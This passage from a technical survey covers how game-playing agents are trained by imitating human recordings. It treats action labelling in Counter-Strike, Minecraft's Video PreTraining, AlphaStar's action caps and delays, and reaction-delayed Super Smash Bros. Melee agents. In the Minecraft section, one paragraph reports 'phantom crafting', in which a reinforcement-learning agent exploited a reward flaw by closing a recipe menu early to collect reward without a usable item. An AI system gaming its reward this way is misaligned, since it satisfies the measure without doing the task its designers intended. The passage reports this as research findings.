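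*Diffusion for World Modeling* attributes this error to the rarity of repeated jumps in the recordings, and predicts that more data and a larger model will fix many such faults. The labelling method suggests a different cause. If the rules inferred jumps from the character's movement, they would have missed every mid-air press of the jump key, however often players pressed it. More scraped recordings would then add no labelled examples of a press having no effect, but even a short recording with logged keys might.

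Pearce and Zhu inferred the actions in the 95-hour dataset, but Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, list it as having "exact actions", which they define as actions logged by the game.

### Newer recordings of shooters

Match replays are now a better source of strangers' play than scraped spectator recordings. A replay file stores what the game needs to reproduce a match, including which buttons each player held, so researchers can recover the keys and render the video afterwards. *EgoCS-400K* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used replays to collect more than 10,000 hours of professional play from *CS:GO* and its successor, *Counter-Strike 2*. That is over 100 times as much as Pearce and Zhu scraped, and the movement keys did not have to be guessed.

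The logged button presses include some that had no effect, such as trying to fire while drawing a weapon. Guo and colleagues leave these out of their written descriptions of the videos, but the button data still contain them. They infer mouse movement from the change in viewing direction between ticks, the game's internal time steps. *Counter-Strike 2* runs at 64 ticks a second.

Ma and colleagues also recover buttons from *Counter-Strike 2* replays, and part of their collection includes raw mouse movement. Their video runs at 16 frames a second, so each frame covers four ticks, and a button can change between frames. They film each player in first-person spectator mode, as Pearce and Zhu did, so anyone who trains an agent on these videos should check whether they include the damage bars.

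Both teams built their datasets mainly for world models and have not reported how well an agent trained to imitate the players would perform. Using replays also doesn't change the conditions the demonstrators played under. Professionals hear footsteps, talk to teammates and use every control in the game, so an agent without sound or a crouch key would face the same mismatches as before.

The alternative is to log people's inputs on their own computers. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, paid people to play 3D games while their inputs were logged, and trained a single agent on many of the games. They still found a large difference between the training pictures and those the agent received during play. They traced it to compressing the training videos but not the agent's pictures, and to using different programs to shrink the pictures for training and for play. They reduced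 the problem by varying the compression during training and using the same resizing function in both places.

They do not report by how many points this mismatch lowered the score. Their example is still a useful warning, because a person would hardly notice either difference and all the action labels were correct. For videos without an input log, Yue and colleagues inferred the actions with a trained network instead of hand-written rules. The next section covers this approach, which Pillai and colleagues have since studied for movement controls.

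Accurate labels are not enough to produce a good player. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained an agent on 474.7 hours of play in the 1996 shooter *Quake* with logged keyboard and mouse inputs, five times the length of the scraped *CS:GO* recordings. The game waited while the agent chose its actions, so slow computation could not affect its performance. The agent killed at least one enemy in 38 of 40 attempts at the first level but never finished the level within the two-minute limit. Malyshau considers the failures consistent with policy-induced shift and proposes collecting corrections for the situations where the agent goes wrong.

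Mouse control may also have contributed. The *Quake* agent predicts mouse movement as a continuous number, with a loss that behaves like squared error when errors are small. It can therefore average two routes, as the first *CS:GO* agents did. Mouse sensitivity is another possible problem. Malyshau ran this agent at a sensitivity of 6.0 but used 3.5 for a larger agent whose training data included the same *Quake* recordings. At 6.0, the same mouse movement turns the view 1.7 times as far. Unless the two systems scale their outputs differently, at least one of them turned by a different amount than the players it had learned from.

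## Minecraft: a keyboard-and-mouse interface shared by people and agents

Pearce and Zhu brought their strong player's controls closer to the agent's by ruling out the keys that the agent lacked. A project can go further and give the person and the agent the same interface from the start. Having the person use the agent's controls can make the demonstrations clumsy, while having the agent use the person's controls makes the task harder to learn by trial and error. The best-known attempt to give an agent human controls was made in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools from them.

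### Demonstrating through the agent's controls

In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) had people play using the agent's controls. They built eight tasks, called Hard-Eight, in a first-person 3D world where the objects, colours and starting positions change with every attempt. In the Baseball task, the player must find a stick, knock an object off a tall stand, carry the object to a sensor that opens a door, and collect an apple in the next room. In most tasks the apple is the only reward, and reaching it takes hundreds of actions.

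At each step, the agent chooses one of 46 actions, such as walking forward, turning slowly or rotating a held object. The demonstrators used a keyboard and mouse, but the software mapped their inputs to the same 46 actions, so the agent could send every recorded action. This made control less natural, since a player can't walk and turn in the same step.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compromised on the action repeat, setting it to two. Repeating each action four times, as on Atari, made movement so jerky that the tasks became too difficult for the demonstrators. Without any repeat, the agent would have needed more decisions to finish each task.

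Three experts recorded a total of 100 demonstrations per task. R2D3, an agent with a memory, learned action values from both these demonstrations and its own play, much as DQfD does. It learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average demonstrator in four. DQfD, a behavioural clone and a version of R2D3 without demonstrations all failed to learn any of the tasks.

The clone failed even though it had the same action space as the demonstrators and the same kind of network as R2D3. The likely cause is policy-induced shift, since a hundred recordings can't cover rooms that change every time. R2D3 could practise in unfamiliar situations, and it used the recordings mainly to guide its exploration. In four of the six tasks it learned, it did best when only about one training sequence in 256 came from a person.

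The interface made some demonstrations worse. Rotating a held object was awkward, so people struggled to line up the stick in Baseball, and the trained agents became much more efficient at it. In Throw Across, where the player must throw an object over a gap, only 54% of the demonstrations succeeded. R2D3 failed to learn this task from the original 100 demonstrations, but learned it in every training run after the team added 30 more. Without recordings of people using freer controls, we can't tell how many throws failed because of the interface rather than the task.

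### Earlier Minecraft agents and their shortcuts

MineRL, released in 2019, combines an environment for Minecraft agents with a dataset of human play. Ishida (2024) reports in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* that the dataset contains more than 60 million frames, each paired with an action. Agents of that period usually played a simplified version of the game. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) write in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that these agents acted at a lower frame rate than people and had ready-made commands for crafting and attacking. MineRL also removed the health display, item bar and moving hand from the picture, although many agents received a list of their items as data instead.

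Human recordings are hard to convert for an agent that crafts items with a single command. Suppose a player takes five seconds to open a menu, drag logs onto a grid and take out planks. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, the recording has 100 frames of cursor movements and clicks, but the agent does all of this with one "craft planks" command. Whoever converts the recording must choose which frame gets the command and what to do with the other 99.

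Researchers accepted this mismatch because the human interface is very hard to learn by trial and error. To collect one log, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step would do this with probability 1/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

### Video PreTraining

Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave their agent the human interface anyway and relied on recorded play to get past this obstacle. The agent uses the keyboard and mouse 20 times a second, and crafts by dragging items around a menu. Their method, VPT, has six steps:

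1. Pay contractors to play Minecraft, and log their screens and inputs.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings.
3. Collect online videos of Minecraft and discard the unsuitable parts.
4. Use the model to infer the player's inputs in every remaining frame.
5. Train a policy on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.
6. Fine-tune the policy on a narrower set of recordings, by reinforcement learning, or both.

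The contractors played the normal game through a recorder built on the same game engine as the agent's environment. They earned $20 an hour, so 70,000 hours of recordings would have cost $1.4 million in pay alone. Baker and colleagues trained their best inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours.

### Why the labelling model may look ahead

A policy has to choose each action from the current and earlier frames, because later frames don't exist yet when it acts. It therefore learns π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). An inverse dynamics model labels recorded video, so it can use every frame in the clip and learn p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where T is the last frame.

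Later frames make the labelling model's task much easier. A player standing in front of a tree might be about to chop it, jump or open a menu. A policy has to predict what the player intends, but the labelling model's input includes the frames in which the tree starts to crack or a menu appears. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a behavioural clone trained on the same recordings.

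The model processes 128 frames at once, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before and the two after, and accuracy depended heavily on this layer. Frames near the end of a clip have few frames after them, so the team moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the predictions for the middle 64.

The model predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement on contractor recordings kept out of training. Having measured accuracy is an advantage over the hand-written rules used for *Counter-Strike*, whose error rate nobody reported. But the model was meant to label online videos, and its accuracy may have been lower on those because they often had different display settings. The team varied the colours, brightness and position of the training images, which probably helped.

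The labels didn't have to be perfect. Baker and colleagues trained several labelling models on different amounts of contractor data, used each to label the same videos, and trained a clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the labelling model had been trained on at least 10 hours of data, and they made crafting tables only when it had at least 50. Data beyond the first 100 hours, which cost about $2,000 to record, brought little or no further gain.

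### Choosing videos that match the agent's game

An online search returned about 270,000 hours of video, and much of it did not match the game the agent would play. Some people played on consoles with a controller, and others covered part of the screen with a logo or a video of their face. Some videos also showed modes other than survival, the agent's mode, in which players start with nothing and must gather or make everything they need.

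The team first rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained terms such as "xbox", "timelapse" or "multiplayer". Five workers then sorted 8,800 sample images into clean survival play, survival play with something added to the picture, and everything else. The team trained a classifier on these images and ran it on three frames per second of the remaining footage, which left about 70,000 hours of video.

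Baker and colleagues expected that a large enough model with enough data could also have learned from the unfiltered videos. They filtered mainly to keep the project simple and save computation.

### Mouse movements and key combinations

Like the *Counter-Strike* agent, the policy chooses mouse movements from a fixed grid. Each axis has 11 options, spaced more closely near zero. Dragging an item to the right square of a crafting menu takes more precision than turning the view, and in early tests the uneven spacing improved crafting. The people in the recordings could move the mouse freely, so rounding their movements to the grid still introduces some error.

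The first version also predicted every key separately, like the *Counter-Strike* agent. Baker and colleagues replaced this with a choice among 8,641 combinations of key presses, each with or without mouse movement. If the mouse moves, the agent then chooses one of the 121 grid positions. Most game statistics changed little, but the new version stood still much less often.

### Why idle frames teach an agent to stand still

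People touch neither the keyboard nor the mouse in 35% of frames. They may be waiting for something in the game, thinking, or fetching a glass of water. Early clones trained on all the frames were often idle more than 95% of the time.

A perfect copy would be idle 35% of the time, so the recordings alone don't explain the figure. The likely cause is that idle frames come in long runs, during which the screen hardly changes and the recorded action is nearly always to keep doing nothing. When the player moves again, it is often for a reason the screen doesn't show, such as returning from the kitchen. The clone can therefore learn to do nothing when the screen is still, and doing nothing keeps the screen still, much as with the car that never pulls away at a green light.

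A small error can cause this. Suppose people start an idle spell on 3.5% of active frames and end it on 6.5% of idle frames. In the long run, they are idle 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.065) = 35% of the time. A clone that starts idle spells just as often but ends them on only 0.2% of idle frames is idle 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.002) = 95% of the time.

Baker and colleagues dealt with the problem by deleting every idle frame from the training data, which increased crafting. They later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better, but they had already trained their largest models.

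Short pauses may matter because some inputs contain them. A double click, which gathers identical items into one stack, consists of a press, a release and another press. If the mouse is still, the frame between the presses has no input, and deleting it turns the double click into one long press. Deleting frames also makes the training footage jump forward where the agent's game would not.

The version that predicted each key separately often stood still, even though its training data had no idle frames. If half the players in some situation press only "forward" and the other half press only "jump", this version gives each key a probability of one half, so it presses neither key a quarter of the time.

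### What the agent learned

The cloned policy learned to chop trees, make planks and turn them into crafting tables. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds, or 970 actions, to make a first table. But in an hour of play, the policy made an average of 0.19 tables, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors.

The amount of data made a large difference. Clones trained directly on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play made no crafting tables, even though their labels were exact and their images came from the agent's own game engine. Clones made tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of labelled online video.

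The contractor recordings were much more useful for fine-tuning than online videos. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, after which it made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make wooden and stone tools. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 hours of online videos of the early game, it made only 2.5 times as many tables and learned no new skills. The house recordings had exact labels and the right display, but they showed a task that calls for tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the recording method.

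For the hardest test, the team used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. One that started from the policy fine-tuned on early-game videos obtained these items:

| | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | over 80% of games | almost 20% | 2.5% |
| Contractors | 57% | 15% | 12% |

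Earlier agents with simplified controls found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games. Agents have since progressed much further in the game by avoiding the human interface. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that control their characters by running code, so there are no mouse movements to match.

The choice of human recordings also affected which behaviors reinforcement learning found. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes "phantom crafting", in which an agent clicked on a recipe and closed the menu too soon. The item appeared in its inventory and earned a reward, but the agent could not use it. The flaw was in the reward, not in how people were recorded. Even so, phantom crafting happened when training started from the general policy but not when it started from the one fine-tuned on early-game videos. The researchers think those videos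 had given the fine-tuned policy a stronger habit of crafting properly. This is plausible, but Baker and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

### What still differed after the interfaces matched

Sharing a keyboard and mouse did not make the set-ups identical:

| | Online players | Contractors | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness setting | varies, often 2 | 0 | 2 |
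| Picture | varies | 1280×760 window | 128×128 pixels |
| Mouse movement | free | free | 11 options per axis |
| Keyboard | all keys | all keys | game controls only |

The missing keys matter little because their absence mainly prevents the agent from typing a search into the recipe book, which it can browse with the mouse instead. The small picture is a more serious limit, as 128×128 was the lowest resolution at which the team could still make out the menus. The agent also receives no sound, so it can't hear a zombie approaching from behind.

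Timing also differed between human and agent play. In the ordinary game, the world advances 20 times a second, but the picture usually refreshes 60 to 100 times a second, and parts of the landscape may be missing while they load. The agent's version updates the world and the picture together, which avoids the missing landscape and lets the game run slower or faster than real time. Human players couldn't change the game's speed this way. Baker and colleagues don't report how much lag the recordings contain, and the labelled actions still include the players' reaction delay.

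There is some evidence that the visual differences mattered. As the policy trained on online videos, its predictions for other online videos kept improving, but after seven passes through the data its predictions for contractor recordings began to worsen. Larger models also predicted online videos better than smaller ones did, but contractor recordings worse. The smallest of three models played best without fine-tuning.

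Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger models had fit the visual details of the online videos too closely. After a few steps of fine-tuning on the house recordings, all three models predicted the other contractor recordings better, and the largest did best. This fits their explanation and suggests that a modest amount of matched data can correct a visual mismatch. But the contractors may also have played differently from people who make videos. The largest model had also trained for twice as many passes as the others, although this can't explain why the smallest model outperformed the middle one.

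### Reusing the VPT recordings

In the MineRL BASALT contest, agents attempt tasks such as building a house or making a waterfall. The organisers adopted VPT's interface in 2022 and supplied 600 hours of demonstrations, along with a version of VPT fine-tuned on each task. Ishida found that this baseline tended to wander, dropping building materials or emptying its water bucket in random places.

Ishida attributes much of this to the policy's 6.4-second memory, which is too short to track the stages of a long task. Rare but important actions were another problem. A player empties the bucket only once per recording, so a clone can predict almost every frame correctly without learning when to do it. Ishida's entry gave rare actions more weight in training. It also switched behaviour after the first "use" action, for example by making the agent turn round and walk away from a new waterfall. The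 entry came third of 63 teams, with an average score of 0.06 against −0.32 for the baseline. The two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43, so these corrections closed only a small part of the gap.

A more recent agent, HiSTEVE, reuses VPT recordings on a larger scale. In *HISTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) combine a language model that plans the next subtask with a network that takes the screen as input and carries out the subtask through keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. They cut human recordings into single-task clips, attached a written instruction to each, and removed duplicates. Their data also include recordings released with JARVIS-VLA, a 2025 Minecraft agent.

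They then rebalanced the training data so that half the examples come from menus and half from the rest of the game, with each major type of task supplying at least 10%. They also added ten scripted runs for every crafting or smelting recipe missing from the data. These changes correct a mismatch in content, because people play the parts of the game that interest them, while the agent may have to follow any recipe. The timing of the human actions stays as recorded, and the network chooses each action from a single frame, so it has little information about what the player was reacting to.

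Tang and colleagues also corrected an ambiguity in the shared interface. The same mouse movement turns the view during normal play but moves a cursor when a menu is open. They gave the network separate output symbols for the two cases, which raised the success rate on a benchmark of 20 short tasks from 41.1% to 61.9%. Also scaling the network's internal signals separately for menus and normal play raised it to 80.7%.

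Those figures include a final stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to help the agent recover when it strays from the demonstrations. Before that stage, the success rate was 65.1%. The complete system, with its planner, reached 85.0%, while the original VPT model averaged 10% on the same tasks. HiSTEVE still struggled with menus, completing only 27.2% of menu tasks on a second benchmark. It often opened the right menu but then failed to place all the items, correct a mistake or collect the result.

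## StarCraft II and Super Smash Bros. Melee: giving agents human delay and speed limits

An agent that uses the same controls as a person can still react sooner, act more often and aim more precisely. This makes its wins against people hard to interpret. It also creates a mismatch between the agent and the human demonstrations, because people's recorded choices depend on how fast they react and how much their hands can do at once. Some projects have therefore slowed the agent down to roughly human speed. Two well-documented cases are AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and a series of agents for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*.

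### From StarCraft replays to training data

In *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and a game lasts about ten minutes. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to copy human replays, then improved it through matches between agents.

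A *StarCraft* replay stores the players' commands, and the game recreates the match by carrying them out again. During playback, a programming interface reports which units a player could observe and which commands the player gave. Vinyals and colleagues obtained actions for 971,000 games this way, without the guesswork that the scraped *Counter-Strike* recordings required. All the players had matchmaking ratings above 3,500, placing them in the top 22%.

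For each command, the policy learned to predict the type of action, the units that carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before the next observation. AlphaStar therefore has no fixed decision rate and can wait for one or many of the game's 45-millisecond steps. In the replays, the natural label for the wait is the time until the player's next command. A player who does nothing for a second then produces one long wait instead of 22 "do nothing" labels, which avoids the runs of idle frames that led early Minecraft clones to stand still. When the team added the agent's components one at a time, adding the predicted waits raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 0% to 7%. Three changes to the network then raised it to 87%.

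The human replays came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II, but AlphaStar played people on version 4.9.3. Balance patches adjust things such as the strength and cost of units, so the same command may have had a slightly different effect. Blizzard, the game's developer, had also changed the set of maps, and the team restricted AlphaStar to the four it had trained on instead of retraining it.

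The interface also leaves out the hand movements behind each command. To order six units to attack, a person has to drag a box around them, press a key and click on a target, while AlphaStar does all of this in one action.

### How well the replay-trained agent played

After training on all the replays, the team fine-tuned the agent on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. The agent then played 30 games with each race anonymously on the official game server. Its average rating was 3,699, which placed it above 84% of ranked players.

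That is a strong result for a clone, but the agent is only about 200 points above the weakest players in the replays and 2,500 below the players it was fine-tuned on. Policy-induced shift probably explains much of the gap, though the new game version and the agent's control delay may have contributed.

Reinforcement learning then raised the ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race, which placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. During this stage, training penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the replay-trained policy. Smaller tests used a scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the Elite bot scores 603. Agents that started from the replay-trained policy reached 1,020 without the penalty and 1,400 with it, while an agent that used no human data reached 149.

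### AlphaStar's camera and delays

People see only part of the *StarCraft* map in detail, so AlphaStar also has a camera and must use actions to move it. Outside the camera's view, the agent receives only the owner, type and position of enemy units, and it can't place buildings. The camera lowered the replay-trained agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 96% to 87%.

In other ways, AlphaStar receives more information than a person. Its input lists units hidden behind others on the screen and the time until each visible unit can attack again. It can also select any set of its units anywhere on the map. It aims on a 256×256 grid, which is less precise than a mouse inside the camera view but more precise outside it. The extra information affects fairness more than imitation, because imitation suffers mainly when the learner observes less than its demonstrator.

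AlphaStar's reaction time has two parts. In live games, network latency and computation add a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also chooses in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later and occasionally several seconds later, so it can react late to unexpected events.

If AlphaStar always waited exactly 370 milliseconds between observations, an unexpected event would come on average 185 milliseconds before the next observation. The response would follow 110 milliseconds after that observation, or about 295 milliseconds after the event. Uneven waits make the average response slower, because an event is more likely to fall within a long wait. For example, if half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370, but the average response would take about 390. AlphaStar's average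 reaction time is therefore similar to a person's, or longer. But if something happens just before a planned observation, AlphaStar can respond in 110 milliseconds, which is faster than a person can react.

The team did not include the 110-millisecond delay in training, so the agent first encountered it in live games. This created a small recording mismatch, and the team does not report how much it hurt the agent's performance.

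### The cap on actions

AlphaStar can carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The cap made no difference to the replay-trained agent, which had learned a human pace from the replays. To test its effect on reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different caps and rated them in matches against other agents:

| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Rating |
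|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the action cap lowered the agent's rating by only four points. Even an agent limited to about 26 actions a minute rated far above the Elite bot. Loosening the cap made the agents worse, possibly because they spent more of their training refining control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

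### Do the limits make the contest fair?

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version was not restricted to a camera view and had a looser limit on its actions, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that was restricted to a camera view then lost a game to MaNa. It was unclear how much of AlphaStar's success came from strategy rather than speed, and the team tightened the limits before the 2019 matches.

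One objection to the new cap is that agent actions and human actions are counted differently. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one agent action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, because it combines a selection, an ability and a target. The cap of 264 agent actions a minute could therefore allow as many as 792 on that counter. The five-second window also allows bursts. In principle, an agent could use all 22 of the window's actions in one second of a decisive fight, one per game step, and then wait four seconds.

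The measured rates partly answer this objection. The table shows effective actions per minute, as counted by the game, for AlphaStar and for human players on the same server:

| | Average, agent / people | Exceeded 0.1% of the time, agent / people | Maximum, agent / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

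AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute than people did, and its peaks were much lower. But the human peaks are a poor measure of dexterity. The maximum for human Zerg players, 4,166 actions a minute, is 69 a second, which probably comes from holding down a key that repeats a command. That takes far less skill than issuing the same number of separate, accurately aimed commands.

The cap also doesn't limit precision. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that agent actions are hard to compare with human ones because a computer can precisely carry out a different action at every step. They add that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in matches between humans and computers.

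The AlphaStar team's main reply is that professional players approved the conditions. TLO judged AlphaStar's control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and noticed that it missed things when several happened at once. Another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, credited it with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". These expert judgements are not independent, because TLO is an author of the paper, and MaNa and Kelazhur advised the team.

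The ratings under different caps are better evidence that AlphaStar did not depend on a high action rate. However, they come from shortened training on one map, with Protoss on both sides, and from matches against other agents. They also show only how many actions the agent needs. One could test how much it gains from precision by adding random errors to its targets and timing and measuring how far its rating falls.

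### Reaction time in Melee

*Super Smash Bros. Melee* is a 2001 game for the Nintendo GameCube in which players try to knock each other's characters off a platform. It runs at 60 frames a second, and many attacks hit within a quarter of a second, so reaction time matters more than in *StarCraft*.

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent trained by playing against itself, without human data. The agent read positions and other details directly from the game's memory and chose an action every second frame, so it could respond to a change within two frames (33 milliseconds). The average person needs about 15 frames (250 milliseconds). *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) puts the fastest plausible human reaction at 12 frames.

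The 2017 agent scored 65 knockouts against ten ranked professionals and conceded 36. It played Captain Falcon, whose attacks take about 15 frames to become dangerous, so it could exploit its speed less than it could have with many other characters. Even so, Firoiu and colleagues report that the main criticism of the agent was its unrealistic reaction speed.

A control delay makes the Melee agent more human without making it decide less often. The agent still chooses an action on every second frame, but each choice takes effect later. A longer action repeat, where the agent holds each action for more frames, would make low jumps impossible for some characters, because the player has to release the jump button within two frames.

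The 2017 team tried this by giving the network the frames from the whole delay period and the actions it had chosen during them. Agents with a delay of two or four frames were fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames. Ten frames is 167 milliseconds, which is still shorter than a person's reaction time. The team suspected that the delay made learning harder by separating actions from their rewards.

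### Predicting where the action will land

The 2018 paper also explains that a delayed agent does not know what situation it will be in when its action takes effect. This is a serious problem in *Melee* because a character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as running, jumping or being stunned, and the best action depends on the state.

Firoiu and colleagues put each new action at the back of a queue, and the game carries out the one at the front. The simplest way to handle this delay is state augmentation, which adds the queued actions to the agent's input. In principle, this gives the agent all the information it needs. But with A possible actions and a delay of d decisions, the number of possible states is multiplied by Aᵈ. The *Melee* agents have 54 actions, so a delay of seven decisions multiplies the number of states by 54⁷, or about 1.3 trillion.

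Their solution was to train a second network, P, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. If s is the current state and a₁, a₂, …, a_d are the queued actions, oldest first, the agent computes

ŝ₀ = s

ŝᵢ = P(ŝᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), for i = 1, …, d

The policy then chooses an action for ŝ_d, the predicted state when the action will take effect. During training, the team compares each prediction with the state that followed. They also ignore any reward that arrives before the action takes effect, since the action can't have caused it.

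Suppose the agent chooses an action on every second frame, with a delay of seven decisions. At frame 0, its character is on the ground. Seven actions are already queued for frames 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and the one at frame 4 is a jump. The agent's new choice will take effect at frame 14, when the character will be in the air. A policy given only the current frame might choose an attack that works only on the ground. With forward prediction, the policy's input shows the character in mid-air, so the policy can choose an attack that works in the air.

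Forward prediction does not help with surprises. Suppose the opponent starts an attack at frame 1 that hits at frame 12. The game state at frame 0 contains no sign of the attack, so the agent cannot predict it. The agent first observes the attack at frame 2, and its response takes effect at frame 16, after the hit. On average, this agent responds 14.5 frames, or about 242 milliseconds, after an event. The queue adds 14 of these frames, and observing only every second frame adds the other half frame.

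### Testing the delayed Melee agents

The team first measured the effect of delay without prediction. Delays of up to 333 milliseconds substantially lowered scores in five of six Atari games, and results were mixed in the sixth, *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Melee*, longer delays made agents learn more slowly and perform worse against the built-in opponent.

They then trained *Melee* agents with a delay of four decisions to predict zero, two or four steps ahead. Against the built-in opponent, prediction did not help, probably because that opponent is easy to exploit and the extra network slows training. But when the agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps won clearly.

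The final test was against Professor Pro, then the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world:

| Delay, in decisions | Average reaction | Steps predicted | Days of training | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0–6 |
| 6 | 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3–5 |
| 7 | 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2–5 |

Prediction seems to have helped a great deal, since the agent that used it won three games after less than half as much training. But with only six to eight games per agent, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The team could not test a delay of nine decisions against people because the agent took too long to compute its predictions at that delay.

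The prediction network treats the opponent as part of the environment instead of modelling it separately. It also predicts positions by minimising squared error, so when the opponent is equally likely to dash left or right, the network predicts the average of the two positions. The first *Counter-Strike* agent averaged its mouse movements in the same way.

### Melee agents trained on human replays

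Project Slippi, which began in 2019, added replay files to an emulated version of *Melee*, so agents could learn from large numbers of human replays. These files record the game state and both players' controller inputs on every frame.

In *project nabla writeup* (2022), a developer trained agents on these replays, using about 20,000 games for each popular character, and then improved them through self-play. The agents had a delay of only two frames. After imitation learning alone, the Falco agent scored fewer than 30% of the knockouts in matches against the strongest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning raised this to more than 80%.

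After a small amount of reinforcement learning, the agents often still behaved as if they had human reaction times, probably because a clone learns how late people press each button. A network with enough memory can reproduce this lateness without any added delay. With more reinforcement learning, the agents increasingly exploited their fast reactions and became less humanlike. They also overused powerful attacks that leave the attacker exposed if they miss, which the developer attributes partly to those fast reactions.

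An added delay matters most once an agent starts to learn from rewards. Both AlphaStar and Nabla used a penalty for departing from the human policy, which discourages superhuman timing but does not rule it out. With a fixed delay, the agent cannot respond to a surprise until the delay has passed.

Nabla's clones also copied "hand warmers", the fast inputs that players make to keep their hands warm during a match. Like the *Counter-Strike* agent's pauses at the edge of an imaginary mouse pad, this habit is useful only to a player with a physical body.

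Several later clones have almost no delay. Hamelink (2025), in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained networks to predict the controller inputs for the next frame. The design came from Eric Gu, whose own agent, HAL, learned from three billion frames and won about 95% of matches against the strongest built-in opponent when both played the character Fox. Lee, Hu and Do (2025), in *Training Super Smash Bros. Melee Agents*, trained a clone on only 525 replays, or roughly a million frames. It averaged 0.375 knockouts per match against a built-in opponent and often failed to get back to the platform after being hit. These scores are weak evidence of how the agents would fare with human reaction times, because the built-in opponent is predictable.

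Even without an added delay, the timing of the labels matters. *Upload MIMIC character checkpoints + model card* (2026) describes clones of four *Melee* characters trained on about 95,000 replays. An early version of the data leaked information about the correct button presses into the network's input, and the developer fixed this by pairing each frame with the buttons from the next one. Without that shift, the game state can already show the effect of the press the network is supposed to predict. The network then accidentally becomes an inverse dynamics model, which can score well on recordings but is useless for choosing actions.

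MIMIC's developer also found a mismatch in the action space. Skilled players often "wavedash", which means dodging from the air into the ground to slide along it. HAL's output had no option for the shoulder button that triggers the dodge, so its clones could not wavedash, no matter how many examples the replays contained. MIMIC added the option, but a bug in the code that sent inputs to the game discarded the button press until April 2026.

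### Cloning with a matched delay

An agent can also learn from human replays with a human-length delay from the start. Lu and colleagues' agent for *Grand Theft Auto V* did this by combining an action offset with an equal control delay.

Firoiu's later *Melee* project appears to have the same arrangement. In *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, vladfi1 reports that starting from human replays makes the agent play much more like a person than earlier agents. According to *Julia Slippi Ai*, a set of notes on the project's code, the delay is a setting of the policy, and a queue holds the agent's outputs until they are due. Reinforcement learning then continues training the cloned policy, with a limit on how far it may move from the original.

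The best delay depends on how fast the recorded players reacted. Suppose a player responds to an event after 15 frames. An agent with a 12-frame delay sees the event three frames before it has to choose the matching input, so it only needs to remember the event for that long. An agent with an 18-frame delay has to choose its input three frames before it sees the event, so it can only guess. The delay should therefore be no longer than the fastest reactions in the data.

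State augmentation is possible here too, because the replay contains the inputs the player made during the delay. But players often hold the same input for many frames, so a clone that receives its own pending inputs may learn to repeat the latest one, like the car that stays stopped after the light turns green.

One could measure the benefit of a matched delay by training clones on the same replays with delays of 0, 6, 12 and 18 frames and testing them against the same human players, before and after reinforcement learning. None of these projects reports such a comparison.

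### What a fixed delay leaves out

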